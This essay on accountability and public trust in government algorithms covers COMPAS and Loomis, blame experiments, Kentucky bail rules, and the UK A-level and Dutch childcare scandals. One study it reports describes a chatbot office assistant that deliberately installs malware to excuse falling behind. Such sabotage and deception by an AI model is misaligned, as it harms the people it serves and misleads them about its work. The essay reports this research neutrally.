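Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, support a limited number of queries for similar reasons. They point out that advice on how to succeed next time concerns things a person can change, such as her savings, while evidence of discrimination often concerns things she can't, such as her race. They would also provide case workers, because many people would not know what to ask. For mistakes in the data, they think showing people their records is simpler.

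Loomis already had that kind of record. If he had been able to query the tool, he could also have changed the gender entered and seen how much his scores fell, or replaced 12 arrests with six. If entering an older age had lowered his violence score from 9 to 4, he could have told the judge that the original score mostly reflected his youth. Fifty queries would have been enough to change each of the 21 answers once, but not to test how all 210 pairs of answers worked together.

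Loomis would probably still have lost. The court thought that using gender was legitimate, so proof that it raised his score would not have helped. Queries would have shown how the program behaves, but he would have needed data on reoffending in Wisconsin to show whether its predictions come true. Another model might have been more useful. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If that model had rated Loomis a low risk, he would have had the second kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe, although his 12 arrests make a low rating unlikely.

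The greatest obstacle was the judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score. Huang and Grote set aside cases in which a human makes the final decision, because a challenger also has to know how that person used the prediction. Stewart would allow queries in such cases, and argues that if a score had no influence, the organisation should explain why it uses the program. It is fair to ask Wisconsin's officials for that explanation, but it would not have shortened Loomis's sentence. Queries would be most useful after the background report and before sentencing, when the judge has not yet committed to a decision, but Stewart's 30 days start only after an unfavourable decision.

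The independent test that the Houston teachers' judge had in mind would have helped them more than queries. A teacher could have queried the system with different results for her own pupils, but any error in the code or in other pupils' data would have affected every answer she got. To look for such errors, an independent expert would need the code and all the data, but could examine them in confidence, much as European courts can examine information that a company claims is a trade secret.

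## Who is blamed when an automated decision becomes public

An official whose decision turns out badly can point to the software that recommended it. Legal scholars and ethicists have warned that this could weaken political accountability in two ways. Officials may escape blame for a bad result if they followed the software's advice, and they may get extra blame if they rejected advice that turns out to be right, because they have to explain why they thought they knew better. Both effects would encourage officials to follow the software's advice, whether or not the advice is good.

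An agency can blame its software only if people know about it. One that never mentioned the software while things were going well may be eager to talk about it after a failure, and many people will then hear of it for the first time.

### Judges who follow or reject an algorithm's advice

In 2021 and 2022, researchers tested both warnings on Americans. Every respondent read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decided alone. In the others, the judge received advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed advice to grant probation or rejected advice to imprison the driver. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

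The first experiment combined two samples that resembled the US population, one of 923 people who had passed attention checks and one of 1,842. Judges who followed the algorithm got more blame than judges who decided alone, by 9 percent of the scale, or about 0.8 points. Judges who rejected its advice got about 6 percent more. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce their blame of the judge. The source of the advice, whether an algorithm, a probation officer or both, made no significant difference, and none of the versions changed how likely respondents were to vote for the judge.

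The second experiment repeated the main comparisons with 1,423 other people. The increases were smaller and no longer statistically significant. So there is only weak evidence that following an algorithm increases the blame a judge receives, but fairly good evidence that it does not reduce the blame much.

Respondents who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied on personal judgment, and those who said this assigned more blame. The researchers estimate that this belief explains about two-thirds of the increase in blame, but the increase itself may be due to chance. Compared with people who trusted experts least, those who trusted them most assigned about 33 percent more blame when the judge rejected the algorithm's advice and about 17 percent less when the judge followed it. A judge whose voters trust experts may therefore have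 some reason to follow the algorithm.

These experiments come close to comparing people who were told a computer was involved with people who were not. The judge's decision and the death are the same in every version, and someone who reads only that a judge decided will probably not imagine a computer. But the versions also differed in other wording, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiments could test only one kind of mistake, because when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out, and there is no failure to blame on anyone.

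### Delegating to a machine in the laboratory

A German experiment suggests that machines do offer some protection from blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 people at a university solve ten logic puzzles each. Each then chose whether a stranger's bonus would depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The algorithm was programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. A computer picked one of the chosen answers at random, and the stranger got no bonus if it was wrong.

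The stranger could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and had to set an amount for each possible case before knowing which one had happened. The table shows the average change in pay when the answer was wrong.

| Available delegate | Decision-maker used her own answer | Decision-maker delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | +€0.73 | +€0.83 | €0.10 |
| An algorithm | +€0.85 | +€1.30 | €0.44 |

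On average, strangers added to people's pay even after losing the bonus, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward. They gave significantly more to people who had delegated to an algorithm that failed than to people who had failed on their own. People who had delegated to a person who failed did not receive significantly more. Feier and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to avoid punishment by delegating to machines than to people.

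That conclusion depends on whether the €0.44 advantage is larger than the €0.10 one, and they did not report a test of this. The difference is about €0.35, and their figures imply a margin of error of roughly €0.53 in either direction, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants did not seem to expect an advantage either. About 56 percent delegated to the algorithm and 46 percent to a person, which is not a significant difference, and those who delegated were mainly people who thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

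### Why Kentucky's judges became more lenient

Officials may act on a fear of blame even if the public would not react as they expect. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges decide within minutes, over the phone, whether an arrested person must put up money to get out of jail. A court officer tells the judge whether a checklist rates the defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money from defendants rated low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same.

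Before the law, 90 percent of defendants had low or moderate risk ratings, but judges released only 32 percent without money bail. After the law, lenient decisions increased by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk, even though judges could already get the ratings. This estimate accounts for the law also making all judges consider the ratings, which they had previously used in about 80 percent of cases. This suggests that recommendations affect judges' decisions through more than the information they provide about risk.

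Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less costly for judges. In a simplified version of the model, a judge requires money when

*P*(misconduct) × *C*(misconduct) > *P*(detention) × *C*(detention),

where each *P* is a probability and each *C* is the cost to the judge's reputation. Misconduct counts against the judge only if the defendant went free without money bail, and detention is possible only if the judge required money. Suppose a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct, which would cost the judge 10 units, and a 50 percent chance of being unable to pay, which would cost 3. The expected costs are 2.0 and 1.5, so the judge requires money. If the recommendation lets the judge share the blame for misconduct and lowers its cost to 7, the first figure falls to 1.4 and the judge lets the defendant go. The defendant is no less risky than before.

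The judges' behaviour fits this model, but nobody measured blame. Judges may instead have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because rejecting it required a reason, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. In another version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright says more cautiously that the results fit a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

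Judges seem to think about voters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little. The judges may have wanted the algorithm's protection, or they may have wanted to look tough, in which case they would have detained more people even without an algorithm.

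### Why the findings on blame differ

The Kentucky findings are compatible with the experiments about the drunk driver, because Albright measured what judges did and the experiments measured what the public thought. A judge may overestimate how well a recommendation will protect her. She may also care less about the average voter than about an election opponent or a local reporter, whose reactions the experiments did not measure.

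The source of the advice also differed, because in Kentucky elected legislators had written the recommendation into law. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides*, that some of the blame for a lenient choice "may go to the legislature". A judge who can cite the law has a better excuse than one who can cite only a computer, and any blame that shifts to legislators still falls on people whom voters can hold responsible at the next election.

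In the German laboratory experiment, delegates replaced the decision-maker completely, and participants had no public duty to use their own judgment. The American judge had that duty, and respondents blamed her partly because they thought she had neglected it. The people who assigned blame in Germany stood to lose their own money, whereas the American respondents were reading about a stranger's death.

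Two experiments differ on whether people blame government less when an algorithm is involved in a decision. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by people. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2024) surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens, who blamed the government less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision.

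The countries differ in many ways, including how openly people can criticise the government. The failures differ too, because discrimination implies that somebody was treated worse than others, while an administrative error may look like bad luck. The Dutch respondents also live in a country where an algorithm had contributed to a national scandal a few years earlier. Nobody has varied these factors separately. Research on automated decisions outside government is also mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reports one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when both had made mistakes in the same car, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

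Dutch respondents assigned an organisation more responsibility when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. An agency could therefore slightly reduce its blame by buying software. If the supplier also keeps the formula secret, as the maker of COMPAS did, the agency may be less able to explain what went wrong and also receive less blame.

### When one failure damages trust in other systems

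News of a failure also affects agencies that had nothing to do with it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In most of them, half the participants read about a failure by an algorithm working for a government, and the other half read the same story with "a person" in place of "an algorithm". They then rated how likely another algorithm or person was to make the same kind of mistake somewhere else. Some texts adapted real news articles, including one about Tammy Dobbs, the Arkansas woman who lost care hours, and one about Michigan's false fraud accusations.

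| Failure in the text | What participants then judged | Expected failure after an algorithm failed (1–7) | After a person failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas cut a disabled woman's care | Disability benefits in Kentucky | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Wrong welfare payments in the UK | Social Security payments in Arkansas | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| False fraud accusations in Michigan | Fraud checks in the participant's own state | 5.30 | 4.78 |
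| Wrong unemployment benefits in Michigan | Unemployment benefits in Arkansas | 5.44 | 4.77 |

In every case, people expected more failures after reading about an algorithm. The third group had training or jobs in technology, so ignorance of computers does not seem to explain the result. Longoni and colleagues think it occurs because people see algorithms as much alike. Participants in the fourth study rated algorithms as more similar to one another (5.60) than they rated people who do the same job (4.46). But agencies often build their own programs or buy them from different companies, so a fault in Michigan's software is little evidence of a fault in Arkansas's.

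Everyone in the table's comparisons had read about a failure, so the gap between algorithm and person could reflect what people already thought of algorithms. To rule this out, Longoni and colleagues told some participants that the states' algorithms came from different contractors and had very little in common. The gap then shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19 and was no longer significant. If people simply disliked algorithms, it should have stayed about the same.

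The comparison with a person is also rather artificial, because no state has one employee who calculates everybody's benefits. An office of badly trained staff would be more like a faulty program, and people might expect that kind of failure to recur elsewhere. One of the studies partly tested this by adding a failure by a brand. Expectations of another failure were 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands, so people seem to generalise less from an organisation's failure than from an algorithm's.

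*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found that one AI's misconduct can damage the reputation of other AIs more than one human's damages that of other humans, depending on which group people are asked to judge. Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, who deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. In the first study, with 720 people, this lowered opinions of chatbot assistants and human assistants to a similar degree. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants judged "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". Only the AI's misconduct damaged the reputation of its whole group.

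The second result is unsurprising because "humans, in general" includes the participant's friends and family. People who hear about a cruel benefits officer are more likely to think worse of benefits officers than of humanity. The first study is closer to that situation and found no special penalty for AI, but it involved deliberate sabotage, whereas Longoni and colleagues mostly described wrong calculations. People may believe that AIs share calculation errors but not bad intentions.

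### What the spread of distrust means for disclosure

An agency with a reliable algorithm can lose trust because of another agency's scandal, but only among people who know that it uses one. In a further study, Longoni and colleagues told 200 participants that either an algorithm or a person working for the police in Allegheny County had failed to prevent child abuse. Trust in a Rhode Island police department that also used an algorithm was 2.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.02 for one that relied on a person. A public scandal therefore gives other agencies a reason not to disclose their own algorithms, even if they work well.

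Claimants could lose out as well. In three studies, people who had read about an algorithm's failure said they would be less likely to apply for benefits or consumer protection that another algorithm handled. Among parents and pregnant women, reluctance to apply for family benefits was 3.97 out of 7 in the algorithm case, compared with 2.93 when a person had failed and a person would decide. These participants were only imagining that they needed the money, so someone who does need it may apply anyway and expect to be treated badly.

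The belief that algorithms fail alike explains only part of this reluctance. Longoni and colleagues estimate that expecting another error accounted for 24 to 30 percent of the difference in willingness to apply and about 24 percent of the difference in trust. Much of the rest may come from objections unrelated to the scandal, such as not wanting a computer to decide at all.

Human oversight removed the effect. After reading that Michigan's algorithm had failed, participants rated the chance of error in Ohio at 5.39 if another algorithm would make the final decision and 4.30 if an algorithm would only assist a person. The second rating is slightly below the 4.60 participants gave for a person working alone after reading that another person had failed. As in Waldman and Martin's surveys, oversight reassured people even though they had no evidence that it would prevent mistakes.

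### The UK's exam grades in 2020

Experiments can hold everything constant except the decision-maker, but they cannot show whether a minister would keep her job. Two European scandals give some idea of this, although no one can observe what would have happened in either case without the algorithm.

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. For A-levels, which decide most university places in England, teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used a statistical model to keep results in line with earlier years. In larger classes, the model made little use of the teachers' grades. It calculated how many students should get each grade from the school's recent results and the students' earlier exams, then assigned the grades in order of rank. If nobody at a school had got the top grade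 in chemistry for three years, its best chemistry student was unlikely to get one, however good she was. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to help private schools.

Students received their results on 13 August. Walker (2020), in *How much has the A-level debacle damaged the Conservatives?*, says that the algorithm lowered the results of 40 percent of students. Ofqual's figure of about 39 percent was the share of grades lowered, and most students take three subjects. If lowered grades had been spread at random, about 77 percent of students with three subjects would have had at least one lowered grade. The real share would be smaller if lowered grades were concentrated in certain schools, but it was probably well above 40 percent.

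Students protested, and the government dropped the model on 17 August, four days after the results came out. Each student got the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

Three-quarters of Britons told the pollster YouGov that the government had handled the matter badly. Forty percent wanted the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, to resign, while 21 percent wanted him to stay and 39 percent did not know. Among Conservative voters, only 28 percent wanted him to resign. Walker compares the overall figure with those for two other controversies that year, in which 39 percent wanted the housing secretary to resign for approving a party donor's building project and 59 percent wanted the prime minister's adviser Dominic Cummings to resign for breaking lockdown rules.

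The pollsters asked about competence and resignation, but not how people would divide the blame between ministers, Ofqual and the model, so the results can't show whether the algorithm protected anyone from blame. Many of the people who didn't know whether Williamson should resign may have been unsure who was responsible, or may not have known who he was.

Boris Johnson, the prime minister, tried to blame the software, telling pupils on 26 August that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their results. This was misleading, because ministers had asked Ofqual to keep grades close to those of earlier years, and the model did so. The head of Ofqual resigned, and the government removed the education department's most senior civil servant. Williamson, the education secretary, kept his job for another year. Blame seems to have shifted from ministers to officials rather than to the software,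 which might also have happened after a failure that involved no algorithm.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a risk model, trained on earlier cases, to score applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes. Employees checked the applications with the highest scores, but did not see why the scores were high. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

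Officials used the model to choose whom to check, but the worst harm came from what they did next. They made parents who could not account for a small part of their costs repay the whole allowance. A mother who received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share might owe all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. Officials also treated many parents as fraudsters and refused them ordinary repayment plans. Tens of thousands of families got into financial trouble, and some lost their homes.

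The model played no part in some of these families' cases. In the best-known investigation, which began in 2013, staff suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud, and in 2014 they stopped payments to about 300 of its clients. Parents knew the money had stopped, but not what the authority suspected them of. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out.

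Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for the Eindhoven parents, fought the tax authority in court for years, and the National Ombudsman criticised its conduct in 2017. From 2018, journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws exposed how the authority had treated parents, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing ministers for answers. The role of nationality in the risk model became public only later. Like the care recipients in Arkansas, the families and journalists uncovered the injustice before they uncovered the algorithm.

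In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. Two months later, Rutte's party came first in the general election and increased its seats from 33 to 34 out of 150. The four governing parties together went from 76 seats to 78, and Rutte became prime minister again.

Some voters did respond to the scandal. Omtzigt, who belonged to one of the governing parties, received more than 300,000 personal votes. But Leijten's opposition party lost five of its 14 seats, so exposing the scandal did not always win votes. The pandemic dominated the campaign, and many people supported the government's handling of it.

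### A single morning or many years

| | UK exam grades | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| When people learned the result | All on the same morning | One family at a time, over years |
| What they could compare it with | Their teachers' grades and their classmates' results | Their own earlier payments |
| Who knew about the model beforehand | Schools, journalists and many students | Very few outside the tax authority |
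| Time until the practice changed | Four days | About five years after the Eindhoven families lost their payments |
| Political result | Two senior officials left, and the minister stayed | The government resigned, and its leader returned after an election |

The British model lowered about 280,000 grades on one day, and everyone involved could see that it had happened to others. If 30,000 Dutch families had lost their allowances at a steady rate over six years, there would have been about 96 new cases a week, or roughly one for every four municipalities. A parent might never meet anyone else with such a debt, and she might not mention her own because the authority had accused her of fraud. Robodebt also reached people one letter at a time, over about four years.

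British students had other advantages. University places depended on a decision within days, so the government had nothing to gain from delay. Teachers had already produced a full set of replacement grades, and using them cost ministers little money. The students came from every kind of family and constituency, including those of Conservative politicians. In the Netherlands, many of the parents had low incomes or a migrant background, the courts had backed the tax authority, and correcting the harm required large compensation payments. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference in speed came from visibility and how much from these other factors.

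Awareness of the algorithm probably mattered less in Britain than everybody getting their results at once. If Ofqual had not mentioned a model, students would still have noticed that their grades were lower than their teachers had expected. But they might have blamed a marker or a clerk and appealed one by one. Because they knew one method had produced all the grades, they could demand that the government drop it.

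Britain corrected the decisions faster, but its minister faced milder political consequences than the Dutch government did. A quick reversal may protect politicians, because it ends the news coverage before an inquiry can establish who knew what. Even the Dutch resignation had limited effect, since the election was only two months away and the ministers stayed on as caretakers.

### Separating the algorithm from everything else

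Public approval of the British government fell to its lowest level of the year around the time of the exam results. But it had been falling since March, and Walker points out that it was still higher than on the eve of the 2019 election, which the Conservatives won easily. Johnson's favourability had dropped from 66 percent in April to 44 percent at the start of August, before any A-level student had received a grade. The pandemic explains that drop much better than the algorithm does.

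The Dutch figures are even harder to interpret because the scandal overlapped with the pandemic. In Statistics Netherlands' annual survey of adults, roughly two in five trusted the lower house of parliament in 2019 and about half did in 2020. Trust fell in 2021, and by 2022 it was well below its 2019 level. The fall could be a response to the scandal, over which the government resigned in January 2021. But trust rose in 2020 even though the press had exposed much of the affair in 2019 and a junior finance minister had resigned over it that December. People in many countries rallied behind their institutions when the pandemic began, and some of the later fall was the end of that effect.

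Other events in 2021 and 2022 could have lowered trust. The Netherlands had a curfew and riots, the longest government formation in its history, a dispute over farms and nitrogen pollution, and rapidly rising energy prices. A yearly national average can't separate the effects of these events from the effect of the scandal. It would help to compare parents who received the childcare allowance with similar parents who did not, before and after the news broke, but this would still measure the effect of the whole scandal rather than of the risk model.

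The Dutch survey experiment is more informative on that point, because respondents held organisations no less responsible when an algorithm discriminated than when people did. If voters react the same way outside surveys, most of the anger at the tax authority was about what it did to families, and voters would have been about as angry if employees had picked the files by hand.

The scandal may have had a clearer effect on officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) found that citizens acting as decision-makers were more likely to follow advice that matched group stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Shortly after the scandal, they repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and did not find this pattern. They suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. But civil servants may always have been more careful than ordinary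 citizens, and this can't be ruled out without a test from before the scandal.
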